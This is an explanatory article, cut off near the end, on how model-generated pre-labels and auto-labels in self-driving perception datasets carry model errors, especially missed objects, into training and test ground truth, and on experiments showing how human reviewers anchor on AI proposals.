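# Pre-labeling and auto-labeling: how a model's errors become ground truth

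## How models came to write the labels that other models learn from

A self-driving car locates other road users with a perception system, software that turns camera images, radar returns and lidar scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. Nearly all such software learns from examples. Engineers record drives, label the objects and their positions, and train a model to reproduce those labels from the sensor data. They then test the model against labels on recordings that were not used in training. The field calls both the training and test labels ground truth, but "reference labels" is more exact because they are only a person's or a model's description of a scene.

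People labeled the early public driving datasets. Models have since taken over much of the work, in two ways. In pre-labeling, a model proposes labels and a person, the reviewer, confirms, corrects or adds to them. In auto-labeling, a model's output becomes the label without a person checking each item. In both cases, the model that produces the labels is called the labeling model. Its mistakes can become part of the ground truth that engineers use to train and judge other models.

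### What a labeled driving scene contains

The robotaxi company Waymo released one of the best-known hand-labeled datasets. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes its 1,150 scenes, each 20 seconds long and sampled ten times a second. In the lidar data, labelers put a 3D box around every vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and sign within 75 meters. Seven numbers define each box: three for its center, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. Each box also has a class, such as "pedestrian", and an identifier that stays with the same object from frame to frame, so one cyclist's successive boxes form a track. In the camera images, labelers separately drew tight 2D rectangles around each visible object. They drew about 12 million lidar boxes for 6.4 hours of driving. Other datasets use finer categories. For example,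 nuScenes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) has 1,000 scenes and 23 classes.

Waymo's team used 798 scenes for training, 202 for validation (tuning a model during development) and 150 for the final test. The test scenes came from a separate area, so a model isn't tested on streets it has already learned. But the labels are not independent, because one labeling operation, with one set of habits, produced the boxes in both the training and test scenes.

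### How reference labels turn into a score

A detector is a model that takes in sensor data and outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. To judge whether a remaining box is correct, they compute its intersection over union (IoU) with a box in the reference labels, which is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the area or volume they cover together. For example, suppose a car seen from above is 4 meters long and 2 meters wide. If a predicted box is the right size but half a meter too far forward, it overlaps the labeled box by 7 square meters and the two together cover 9, so the IoU is 0.78. If the box is a full meter too far forward, the IoU falls to 0.6. Sun and colleagues require 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians, so the first box would pass and the second would fail.

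Suppose a frame holds ten labeled pedestrians, and the detector outputs nine pedestrian boxes, eight of which match. Precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, is 8/9, or 89%. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is 8/10, or 80%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall.

The reference labels could leave out an eleventh pedestrian. If the detector misses her too, its true recall is 8/11, or 73%, but its measured recall stays at 80% because the calculation counts only labeled people. If the detector finds her, her box matches no reference label and counts as a false alarm, so its measured precision drops to 80% even though it found one more real person.

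Changing the test labels can change a model's score considerably. Chan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, trained a detector on the original labels of KITTI MoSeg, a small driving dataset, and scored it twice on the same images. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.80 against the original test labels and 0.88 after a person deleted boxes that enclosed no vehicle or a fully hidden one.

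### Why labeling moved from people to models

The first reason is that models can label data for far less money than people can. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* that a person needs seven seconds to draw a 2D box. At that speed, the 1.29 million boxes in the training set of BDD, a large collection of driving images, would take about 2,500 hours and cost $46,000 at a cheap labeling service's rates. A model labeled the training set in under 20 minutes, using 29 cents' worth of rented computing.

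Boxes in 3D take longer to draw. *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) gives a time of roughly 114 seconds per box for an earlier manual method and about four to six seconds for its own, in which a pre-trained detector helps the labeler. At 114 seconds each, 12 million boxes would take 380,000 hours. Professional tools are presumably much faster, but even at six seconds each, the boxes would take 20,000 hours.

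But the models' labels did not match the human ones. Griffin and colleagues compared the two using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only when both are perfect. Their best labeling model scored 0.79 on ordinary web photographs and only 0.50 on the driving images. These were off-the-shelf, general-purpose models, and a system built for driving should do better. Griffin and colleagues also warn against keeping only high-confidence labels, because a high threshold leaves too many objects unlabeled.

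The other reason models began writing labels is that datasets became too large to label by hand. The hand-labeled scenes of nuScenes amount to 5.5 hours. Two years later, *NuPlan* (2021) announced 1,500 hours, about 270 times as much, for training and testing the software that plans a car's path. An offline perception system drew the boxes. As *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, such a system doesn't have to run in real time and can use frames from after each moment as well as before it. Waymo also used offline perception to produce the object tracks in its motion dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). By late 2026, the pipeline in *AmodalBox* (2026) could put 3D boxes on the whole nuScenes training set in about 50 hours on four GPUs.

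In *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Schwarzkopf, Merkert and colleagues (2026) consider auto-labeling the only viable option at the scale of a vehicle fleet. They see the field dividing into huge auto-labeled datasets for training and small, carefully made ones for testing, which people still help label. In their own dataset, a model proposes labels for traffic signs and people verify them, but people label the map's lanes by hand because automatic map labeling is not yet reliable. A dataset's general description may therefore not be enough to tell whether a person ever looked at a particular label.

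### Four ways for a label to be wrong

Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, sort label errors into four kinds, which they call drops, spawns, shifts and flips. In plainer words:

| Error | What the reference labels contain | What a reviewer would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted object | No box where an object stands | An object with nothing drawn on it |
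| Invented object | A box where no object stands | A box around empty road |
| Misplaced box | A box of the wrong size or position | Edges that do not fit the object |
| Wrong class | A well-placed box with the wrong name | A van marked as a truck |

Models make all four. *AmodalBox*, for instance, averaged 18.7 boxes per frame on a sample of scenes, and 13.8 after a step that links camera views and removes duplicates.

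Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because nothing on the screen marks them. The other three errors leave a box, so a reviewer who checks every box will at least look in the right place. To find an omission, the reviewer has to search the parts of the scene where the labeling model proposed nothing, and how well people do that after seeing a model's proposals is an empirical question. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm report in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that human review of auto-labels is slow because nobody can predict where the errors will be.

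Software that looks for label errors also has trouble finding missing labels. One method that Schubert and colleagues tested scores how suspicious each existing label is, so it cannot find missing ones. Their own method can. Missing labels were the most common error in two human-labeled photo benchmarks, but the method's top-ranked candidates included almost none until the researchers searched for them separately.

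Some objects are also omitted more often than others. In the 2018 work on detector-assisted labeling, objects were missed mainly because too few lidar points had landed on them, which tends to happen when they are small, distant or partly hidden.

### How errors arise and spread in practice

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 experts about where label errors come from for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. The experts worked at six companies, including a carmaker and a labeling supplier, and four research institutes. From more than 50 hours of transcript, the researchers identified 18 recurring types of error: six of completeness, five of accuracy and seven of consistency. Many of these errors begin as organizational failures that later lead to wrong bounding boxes.

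In a typical chain, the carmaker writes the requirements and passes them to a supplier. One researcher said the requirements are incomplete or altered by the time they reach the labelers. Guidelines can be 140 pages long and still not specify which pedestrians count as relevant, and they don't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Another interviewee had worked with a list of classes written in the United States that didn't include trams, so a labeler in a European city had no correct label for them.

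Errors that get into the labels tend to stay there. A quality expert at the labeling supplier said the most striking gap was the lack of a feedback loop, because teams cannot adjust while they work and "mistakes get repeated". Another interviewee said that checking everything by hand is not economically viable, and that with too few people on quality control, errors go undetected. Pre-labeling adds another way for errors to get through. A university researcher described tools that "rubber-stamped labels" and annotators who "over-trusted tool outputs".

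The study is good evidence that these mechanisms exist, but not of how common they are, because it counted mentions in interviews rather than errors in datasets. This limitation matters most for objects that models miss. Few interviewees mentioned poor pre-labels or large general-purpose models that overlook rare objects. These problems may well be rare, but interviewees can only report errors that somebody noticed, and they wouldn't know about an object that both the labeling model and the reviewer missed.

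### Which errors are shared

Manual labels also contain errors. Chan and colleagues judged about 8% of the original boxes in KITTI MoSeg to be incorrect. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) reports a trial in which 12 experienced labelers drew new 3D boxes on five Waymo recordings, and their boxes agreed at an IoU of only about 81%. That figure measures only placement, because the comparison ignored any box without a counterpart.

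A labeling model's mistakes matter more when they are shared by the training labels, the test labels, and every model that learns from them. Scattered errors do limited harm. When Schubert and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training labels at random, split equally among the four kinds of error, accuracy on driving images fell by no more than about four percentage points. A labeling model's errors are less likely to be scattered, because the model may have a blind spot, a kind of object or condition on which it fails far more often than on average. It will then tend to fail there on every drive. People can share a blind spot too, as the list without trams shows, but a single labeling model applies its own to every frame it labels.

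Shared errors are a particular problem for a car that relies on redundancy. Such a car has separate perception channels, such as camera and lidar, so that one can catch what another misses. If two channels each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one case out of 10,000. If both fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure, they can both miss as many as one in 100. Training both channels on labels from the same model could cause such failures.

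Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual retraining loop, the "data flywheel", in which teams flag a deployed model's wrong predictions, send them back for relabeling, retrain the model and deploy it again. This loop can gradually remove the blind spot only if someone or something flags the errors first.

Suppose a labeling model rarely detects people in wheelchairs. It proposes boxes for everyone else at a crossing, and the reviewer corrects those boxes without adding the missing one. The stored label has no box for the wheelchair user, so training treats that part of the scene as background. The camera and lidar channels both learn from this label. If the team made the test labels in the same way, neither channel's score drops for missing the wheelchair user, and detecting her counts as a false alarm. The next labeling model learns from the same labels and is likely to miss her again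 on the next drive.

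## Setting up pre-labeling: what the model proposes and what the reviewer is asked

A team setting up pre-labeling has to choose a labeling model, a confidence threshold for its proposals, when the reviewer sees them, and what the reviewer is asked to do. Teams often make these choices to save time, but the choices also determine which errors a reviewer can catch.

### Which model proposes

A labeling model usually learns from labels that people drew earlier, as in *CARD* (2026), a driving dataset about uneven roads. The team looked through every frame and kept those with a visible pothole or speed bump. People drew boxes on a random 40% of these frames, and a detector trained on those boxes proposed boxes for the other 60%, which people then reviewed. Since every kept frame has a pothole or speed bump, the detector must have missed something in any frame without proposals. This check doesn't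 catch a second pothole that the detector misses in a frame where it found the first.

Other teams start with a detector they already have. In *Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a detector that combines camera and lidar data and was trained on 500,000 of their own hand-labeled frames. A tracker linked its boxes into trajectories. Annotators then corrected the boxes, repaired tracks that had jumped from one object to another, and checked that each object's speed changed smoothly. Their described tasks don't include looking for objects the detector missed. The same process was used to label the 46 training recordings and the 12 test recordings, so an object that the detector tends to miss could be missing from both sets of labels.

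Any pre-labeling model will tend to repeat the omissions in its training labels, and it can't propose a class that those labels didn't contain.

### A second model for the size of the box

A detector also has to estimate an object's size, which is hard when the lidar reaches only part of a vehicle. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (Chen, Khaitan and Djuric, 2026) describes using a second model for this at the self-driving company Aurora. The method gives up to ten camera images of each detected vehicle to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text and answers in text. The model first judges whether the vehicle is too hidden to identify. If the vehicle is visible enough, it identifies the make, model and generation, gives the factory length, width and height, and flags modifications such as a lifted suspension. The proposed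 box takes its position from the detector and its size from the factory dimensions, and a person then adjusts it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, was off by an average of 26 centimeters in length and about 8 in width and height on 3,821 labeled vehicles. Seen from above, its boxes had an average IoU of 0.88 with the human labels, compared with 0.85 for boxes that used typical dimensions for the vehicle's true type, such as "sedan" or "van". Some of the disagreements were the labelers' mistakes. The lidar had covered only the rear half of one Volvo, and its human label was 62 centimeters too short.

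The method can also show reviewers a size that is plausible but wrong. All five models in the comparison misidentified a partly hidden minivan as an SUV. This error is hard to catch because the proposed size matches a real car and the part of the vehicle that would disprove it is out of view.

Labeling rules cause another kind of error. On Waymo's data, the average IoU fell to 0.77, largely because Waymo's boxes can include side mirrors and antennas, which factory dimensions leave out. One Prius label was 40 centimeters wider than the car's factory width. A team that used factory sizes under such rules would propose boxes that are too narrow for nearly every vehicle.

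Chen and colleagues measured dimensions but did not time any labelers, so the saving in work is reasonable to expect but unmeasured. Their method also cannot recover vehicles that the detector misses, because the vision-language model is only given detections.

### Where to set the threshold

The confidence threshold decides which of the model's boxes the reviewer sees. Suppose a batch of frames contains 1,000 real objects. At a low threshold, the model finds 950 of them with a precision of 60%. The reviewer then sees about 1,580 boxes and has to delete about 630 false ones and find the 50 missed objects unaided. At a high threshold, the model finds 800 objects with a precision of 98%, so the reviewer has only about 16 false boxes to delete but 200 missed objects to find. *Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection* (2020) uses a similar calculation to estimate a reviewer's workload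 from a detector's precision and recall.

*Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning* (2026) quantifies this trade-off by assigning an amount of effort to each reviewer action. Drawing a missing object takes one unit, and refining a badly fitting proposal takes less. Accepting a box, changing its class or deleting it takes the least, since each requires a look and at most one click. The method then picks the threshold for each class that minimizes the total effort.

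A simplified calculation shows where such a threshold should lie. Let *w* be the work of checking a proposed box, as a fraction of the work of drawing one, and let *p* be the probability that the box is right. Showing the box always adds *w* of checking, but saves one drawing if the box is right. On average, this changes the total work by *w* − *p*, so showing a box saves work when *p* is greater than *w*.

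*We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016) provides timings for this formula. Its annotators took 1.6 seconds to accept or reject a box, and the paper cites 26 seconds for drawing one without quality control. That makes *w* about 0.06, so a box is worth showing even with a one-in-sixteen chance of being right. Here *p* is the box's real chance of being right, which can differ a good deal from the model's confidence score. Griffin and colleagues also found that the effect of moving the threshold varied widely between labeling models, so a team can't assume one model's setting will suit another.

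The calculation assumes that the annotator draws every object the model missed. Real reviewers overlook some, which strengthens the case for a low threshold. It also makes labeling hours a misleading guide, because each overlooked object saves the 26 seconds it would have taken to draw.

A low confidence threshold lets through more false boxes, which clutter the screen. *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024) found that adding enough false boxes to double the total made people slower and less accurate. Removing half of the correct boxes lowered accuracy but left the time spent on each image about the same. A low threshold also doesn't help when the model produces no box for an object at any confidence.

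The same trade-off applies to software that checks existing labels for omissions. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) lowered one tool's confidence threshold from 0.95 for its comparison, because predictions above that threshold cover too few objects to reveal many missing labels.

### When the reviewer sees the proposals

Most pre-labeling tools show the model's boxes from the start, but a tool can instead let the person label first and show the boxes afterwards. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared these two arrangements in radiology, partly to measure anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a value shown beforehand.

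Reviewers who see the model's proposals first let through errors they would not have made alone. A box that is slightly too short can look good enough, and a frame with many boxes can look finished even when some are missing. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people who saw a model's wrong predictions became more likely to be wrong themselves. Hiding the proposals until the reviewer has finished avoids this, but the reviewer then has to draw every box, so pre-labeling no longer saves much work. Hiding them is probably practical only for a sample.

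Early proposals can also help people find objects. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) describes a Meta model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". In a video test, people who started from its proposals labeled 9% more objects than people who started from an unlabeled video, but took 40% longer. The proposals drew their attention to places where an object might be. However, this group's process also included separate checking steps, which may explain part of the increase.

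### What the reviewer is asked to do

The reviewer's task has the most direct effect on which errors survive.

| Task | What the reviewer can fix | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no to each box | Invented objects, wrong classes, badly misplaced boxes | Slightly misplaced boxes and every omission |
| Edit the boxes | The above, and the fit of each box | Every omission, and wrong classes if the tool locks them |
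| Edit the boxes and search for missing objects | All four kinds of error | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |

The yes-or-no task is the fastest. Papadopoulos and colleagues started with photographs and a list of the classes in each one. A detector proposed one box per class per image, and an annotator accepted it if its IoU with the real object seemed at least 0.5. After each round, they retrained the detector on the accepted boxes and ran it again on the images where the annotator had said no, excluding the rejected areas. The job took 5.8 hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours for drawing the boxes by hand.

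The resulting detector was nearly as accurate as one trained on hand-drawn boxes, but the annotators were slightly lenient, with 14.8% wrong "yes" judgments and 8.5% wrong "no" judgments. Nearly half of all errors involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the image. To keep the question simple, the researchers also didn't ask whether the image contained more objects of the same class, so in a photograph of five pedestrians, the annotator would confirm only one. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) used this method for about 10% of its training boxes. Each accepted box took 8.5 seconds, compared with 25.5 seconds to draw one for an earlier dataset.

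Editing a model's proposed boxes improves how closely they fit the objects. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to adjust a detector's boxes on images from KITTI, an older driving dataset. Half of them saw colored borders on the boxes whose edges had the highest estimated uncertainty, and their final boxes fit slightly better than the other half's. Participants could not change an object's class, and the score covered only objects that already had a box.

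The study's reference labels suggest how much such a task can leave out. Three of the researchers relabeled the 97 images, adding 430 boxes and deleting 41, which raised the total from 566 to 955. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars that KITTI's human labelers had missed because the cars were small, heavily hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. The detector may have found some of these cars. Where it hadn't, there was no box border to color, and participants could not add a box because the task only let them edit existing ones.

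Searching for missing objects is therefore a separate task that needs its own time. *A Taught-Obesrve-Ask (TOA) Method for Object Detection with Critical Supervision* (2017) allows 2.6 seconds to scan a photograph for missing objects in its high-quality setting and no time in its moderate-quality setting. A driving frame with several camera views and a lidar scan presumably takes much longer, so teams will be more tempted to skip the search. The existing boxes will look just as good if they do.

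### How Segment Anything moved to fully automatic labeling

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) moved one pipeline from manual to automatic labeling in three stages. Their model, also from Meta, draws masks, which mark an object's exact pixels instead of enclosing it in a box.

In the first stage, people clicked on an object, the model drew a mask, and people corrected it. They labeled objects in order of prominence and were encouraged to move on to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds. The team retrained the model six times on the new masks, and the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. This stage produced 4.3 million masks on 120,000 images.

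The first stage favored prominent objects, so the second stage targeted less prominent ones. A detector trained on the earlier masks found the objects it was confident about, and the tool filled in their masks before a person opened the image. The person then searched for the remaining objects and labeled them, whereas the yes-or-no task involves no search. The time per mask went back up to 34 seconds because the remaining objects were harder, but the number of masks per image rose from 44 to 72.

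In the third stage, the model labeled images without human help. The software placed a grid of 32 by 32 points on each image, and the model predicted masks for the objects at each point. The software kept masks that had a high predicted quality and whose shape barely changed when the cutoff for including a pixel moved slightly, then removed duplicates. This produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. The first two stages, in which people helped, had produced 10.2 million masks, less than 1% as many.

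The filters in the third stage remove bad masks, but they can't add objects for which the model drew no good mask, and no person searched for them as people had in the second stage. Missing objects matter less for a model that outlines whatever a user clicks on than for a car's detector, which has to find every pedestrian without a click.

### What SAM 3's verifiers take over from people

SAM 3 does have to find every matching object, so its pipeline includes a check for missed objects. One model suggests a phrase for an image, and another proposes masks for it. A first check accepts or rejects each mask. A second check, which Carion and colleagues call exhaustivity verification, determines whether the accepted masks cover every object that matches the phrase. If they do, the labels are final; if not, a person adds and corrects masks.

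People did both checks at first, and the team used their answers to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, into two "AI verifiers" that took over both checks for most of the data. People still made the corrections, but they saw mainly the images that a verifier had sent them. When the second verifier wrongly marks an image as having no missing objects, its labels become final without a person having looked for the missing object.

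Carion and colleagues compared the AI verifiers with people on items that several annotators had judged. They set one person's answer aside and treated the majority answer among the others as correct. On mask quality, the AI verifier matched that answer 77.7% of the time and the person 75%. On completeness, the AI verifier matched it 81.1% of the time and the person 81.8%. This is good evidence that the verifiers match a typical annotator, although neither was close to perfect. The comparison would miss objects that most of the annotators overlooked, since the majority answer would then be wrong too.

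The verifiers cut the average time per image and phrase from 50 seconds to 23. For phrases that named something absent from the image, which made up 88.5% of the data, the time fell from 30 seconds to 6. For phrases that matched something, it fell from 207 seconds to 152. Most of the saving therefore came from using a model to determine that an image contained nothing to label, and when the model is wrong about this, objects go unlabeled.

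The completeness check also transfers less well to new kinds of images. The mask-quality verifier usually matched people on them without extra training, but the completeness verifier was usually worse than people until it was trained on a few thousand examples of the new kind. A team that moves these verifiers to a new city or sensor can therefore expect the check for missing objects to get worse first.

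Carion and colleagues also labeled a dataset of 39 million images fully automatically. In a test on food and drink, labels made this way were eventually almost as useful for training as human-corrected ones when mixed with high-quality general data. Without that data the gap was larger, which they attribute mainly to missing objects. They left the automatic dataset out of the detector's last training stage, which used only their highest-quality labels.

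### A worked example: pedestrians behind parked cars

In an illustrative example, a fleet records 100,000 pedestrians, 2,000 of them partly hidden by parked cars. The labeling model finds 30% of the partly hidden pedestrians and 98% of the rest. Reviewers edit the model's boxes and search for people it missed. They add 25% of the missed pedestrians who are partly hidden and 60% of the other missed pedestrians.

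| | Partly hidden | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Missed by the model | 1,400 | 1,960 | 3,360 |
| Added by reviewers | 350 | 1,176 | 1,526 |
| Still omitted | 1,050 | 784 | 1,834 |
| Share still omitted | 52.5% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Reviewers repaired almost half of the omissions, so the labels now omit only 1.8% of pedestrians overall. But the labels still omit more than half of the partly hidden pedestrians, who make up 2% of all pedestrians and 57% of the remaining omissions.

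Review also made the labels more uneven. The model missed partly hidden pedestrians 35 times as often as other pedestrians, and the reviewed labels omit them about 66 times as often. The ratio grows whenever reviewers also have more trouble with the objects the model misses more often. Here they understandably do, because a parked car that hides a pedestrian from the model also hides that pedestrian from a reviewer watching the recording.

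The earlier choices change these numbers. If reviewers only edited the model's boxes, all 3,360 omissions would remain. If a lower threshold raised the model's recall on the partly hidden group to 50%, and reviewers still added a quarter of the people it missed, the labels would omit 750 people in that group instead of 1,050. With better searching alone, reviewers would need to add about 99% of the partly hidden people the model missed to reduce that group's omissions to 0.8%. The 25% and 60% are assumptions, and a team can replace them only by measuring what its own reviewers add.

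## What experiments show about people who correct a model's labels

The last example had to assume an addition rate, the share of the objects missed by the model that reviewers add, because experiments on real reviewers provide little evidence about it. Researchers have mostly studied whether reviewers accept wrong proposals and whether they move misplaced boxes. Finding missing objects takes a separate search, so those results are of little use for estimating the addition rate.

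To show whether a model's proposals made people worse at labeling, an experiment usually needs a control group that labels the same items without seeing the proposals. Suppose reviewers let through 30% of the model's wrong labels. If people working alone make the same mistakes just as often, the items are hard and the proposals did no harm. Without a control group, an experiment can still show which errors survive review.

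### How much a proposal changes the choice of class

*Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a small user study in which people classified images, including some of plankton and mouse bones, with and without a proposed class. Many images were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, so the researchers used several answers per image and treated the share of unassisted people who chose a class as that class's true probability.

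Proposing a class made people choose it more often in all four sets of images, by an average of 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points. These averages probably understate the effect of wrong proposals. On average, at least 73% of people would have chosen the proposed class without assistance, which left little room for an increase.

To describe what happens to less plausible proposals, Schmarje and colleagues model the probability *A* that a person accepts a proposal:

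*A* = *δ* + (1\* − *δ*) × *P*

Here *P* is the share of unassisted people who would choose the proposed class. The offset *δ* is the acceptance rate for a class that nobody would choose unassisted, and 1\* is the rate for a class that everybody would choose. The researchers set 1\* at 0.99 because people occasionally reject even an obvious answer. Acceptance rises linearly with *P* between these two rates, which closely matched the user study. People who reject the proposal choose among the other classes in the same proportions as unassisted people.

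For the mouse bones, *δ* was about 0.36. If the model proposes a class that only 20% of unassisted people would choose, the formula gives an acceptance rate of 0.36 + 0.63 × 0.20, or about 49%. If 90% would have chosen the class anyway, acceptance rises only to about 93%. A proposal therefore changes more people's answers when it is less plausible.

The offset ranged across the sets from about 0.10 for small photographs of everyday objects to 0.58 for plankton. Schmarje and colleagues suggest that people accept less likely proposals when image quality is poor. If that holds for driving data, reviewers will be most likely to accept wrong labels for distant, blurred or dark objects, which the labeling model is also more likely to get wrong.

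The formula can also be run backwards to estimate what people would have answered without the proposal:

*P* = (*A* − *δ*) / (1\* − *δ*)

In the mouse-bone example, an acceptance rate of 0.49 gives back the original 20%. This is the main step in CleverLabel, the researchers' correction method, which also adjusts for how often people confuse particular classes. It reduced the bias in all four sets:

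| Images | Chose the class without a proposal | Chose it when proposed | After correction | Offset *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 73.8% | 78.6% | 76.4% | 0.10 |
| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 74.9% | 0.22 |
| Mouse bones | 73.2% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 0.36 |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 0.58 |

The correction removed 65% of the excess for turkeys but only 23% for mouse bones and 20% for plankton. One likely reason is the choice of offset. Teams rarely know their own, so Schmarje and colleagues used a default of 0.1, which is far too low for mouse bones and plankton. With that value, the mouse-bone example comes out at 43% instead of 20%.

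Most driving pipelines couldn't use the correction because it needs several people's answers for each object. If one reviewer accepts a proposed class, the formula can't be used to tell whether she would have chosen it herself. To find *δ*, a team also has to label some objects without proposals. The method can't correct errors where the model proposed nothing.

### Which wrong proposals people catch

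The largest of these experiments used tables of numbers instead of images. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each participant checked ten tables. With each table they saw one proposed figure, described as coming from an AI, and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written the proposals, so they controlled which ones were wrong and how. Only the last seven tables counted toward the results, and four of those had a wrong proposal.

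People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's definition rules, even though the rules were printed at the bottom of each screen. One correct proposal took specialist knowledge to confirm, and only 21% of the answers to it were right.

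Anyone can catch a confused digit by comparing two numbers, but a reviewer has to understand a rule to notice that a label breaks it. Driving labels have both kinds of error. Anyone can see that a bus marked as a pedestrian is wrong, but a box that includes a car's side mirrors looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the guidelines exclude them.

The experiment had no unassisted control group, which Beck and colleagues list as a limitation. People working alone might have broken the same rules just as often. The 31% therefore shows that reviewers often miss rule errors, but not that seeing the proposals caused the failures.

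Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with favorable views accepted more wrong proposals. The skeptics rejected more correct proposals, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favorable group, so a team that hires reviewers without asking about their views may get mostly trusting ones. But the researchers didn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics could explain their accuracy.

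Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the bonus made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small, or that people were already trying as hard as they could. The results for rule errors fit the second explanation, since a bonus can't help people apply a rule they don't understand.

Average review times would not have helped a team that looks for careless review by checking the fastest items. People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong proposals and 55 on correct ones. They also spent the same average time on screens they judged correctly as on those they judged incorrectly.

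The experiment also tested whether the effort of making a correction affected how participants reviewed proposals. Half of them had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a proposal, while the other half only had to reject it. Those who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong proposals, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics found no difference in accuracy.

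Accuracy counts rejecting a good box and accepting a bad one as equal mistakes, which may not suit a labeling team. A reviewer who rejects a good box wastes some time and will probably draw another good one, but accepting a bad box puts an error into the reference labels. A team that cares more about accepting bad boxes should be wary of making corrections laborious, even though overall accuracy held up here. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the proposals and another fix the rejected ones, so that rejecting a box creates no extra work for the reviewer.

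### Experts who abandon a right answer

Crowdworkers reading emissions tables may be easier to mislead than professionals doing their own job. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then saw the same images with a model's estimate after a two-week break. Their unaided estimates served as the control. The model was a working cell detector that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

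When the experts could see the model's estimate, they moved about halfway toward it on average. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw a model's estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%. This anchoring can be rational, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually improves on both. The experts' average error did fall, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time. But they also moved toward the model's estimate when it was poor, though not as far.

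One type of DNA test requires at least 25% tumor cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that cutoff can lead to a misleading test result. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the model's side of the cutoff. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. The model therefore improved the average estimate but did slightly more harm than good at the cutoff. A labeling team could miss a similar problem if it measured only the average fit of its boxes and not how many fell below the IoU needed for a match.

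The 38 harmful switches are 7% of the 560 aided estimates. That percentage understates the risk for an expert who is right when the model is wrong, because the total includes cases where the model was right or the expert was already wrong. But nobody made a second estimate without the model. Some experts would have changed their answers anyway, so the 38 switches can't all be attributed to the model.

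Half of the estimates in each round had a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the experts moved 54% of the way toward the model's estimate, compared with 48% without it. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points with the countdown. More experienced experts relied on the model less.

### Whether reviewers add what the model missed

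In all three of these experiments, every item came with a proposal, so none tested whether people notice something the model left out. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Its annotators marked the small lesions that diabetes causes at the back of the eye. A single photograph can contain many lesions, and the annotator has to find them before outlining them, as with objects in a driving scene.

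In the first phase, three senior specialists marked lesions in 51 photographs by hand. In the second phase, one of these specialists and two junior ones corrected a model's lesion maps for 16 of the photographs. They had to erase false lesions and draw missing ones.

About 90% of the lesions in the corrected maps came directly from the model. The three annotators added 49 lesions by hand: 21 hemorrhages, 19 exudates (fatty deposits), 8 microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and one cotton-wool spot (a pale, diffuse patch). The senior specialist drew 20 of the 21 hemorrhages, which roughly doubled the number in the model's map. One of the two junior annotators drew the remaining one.

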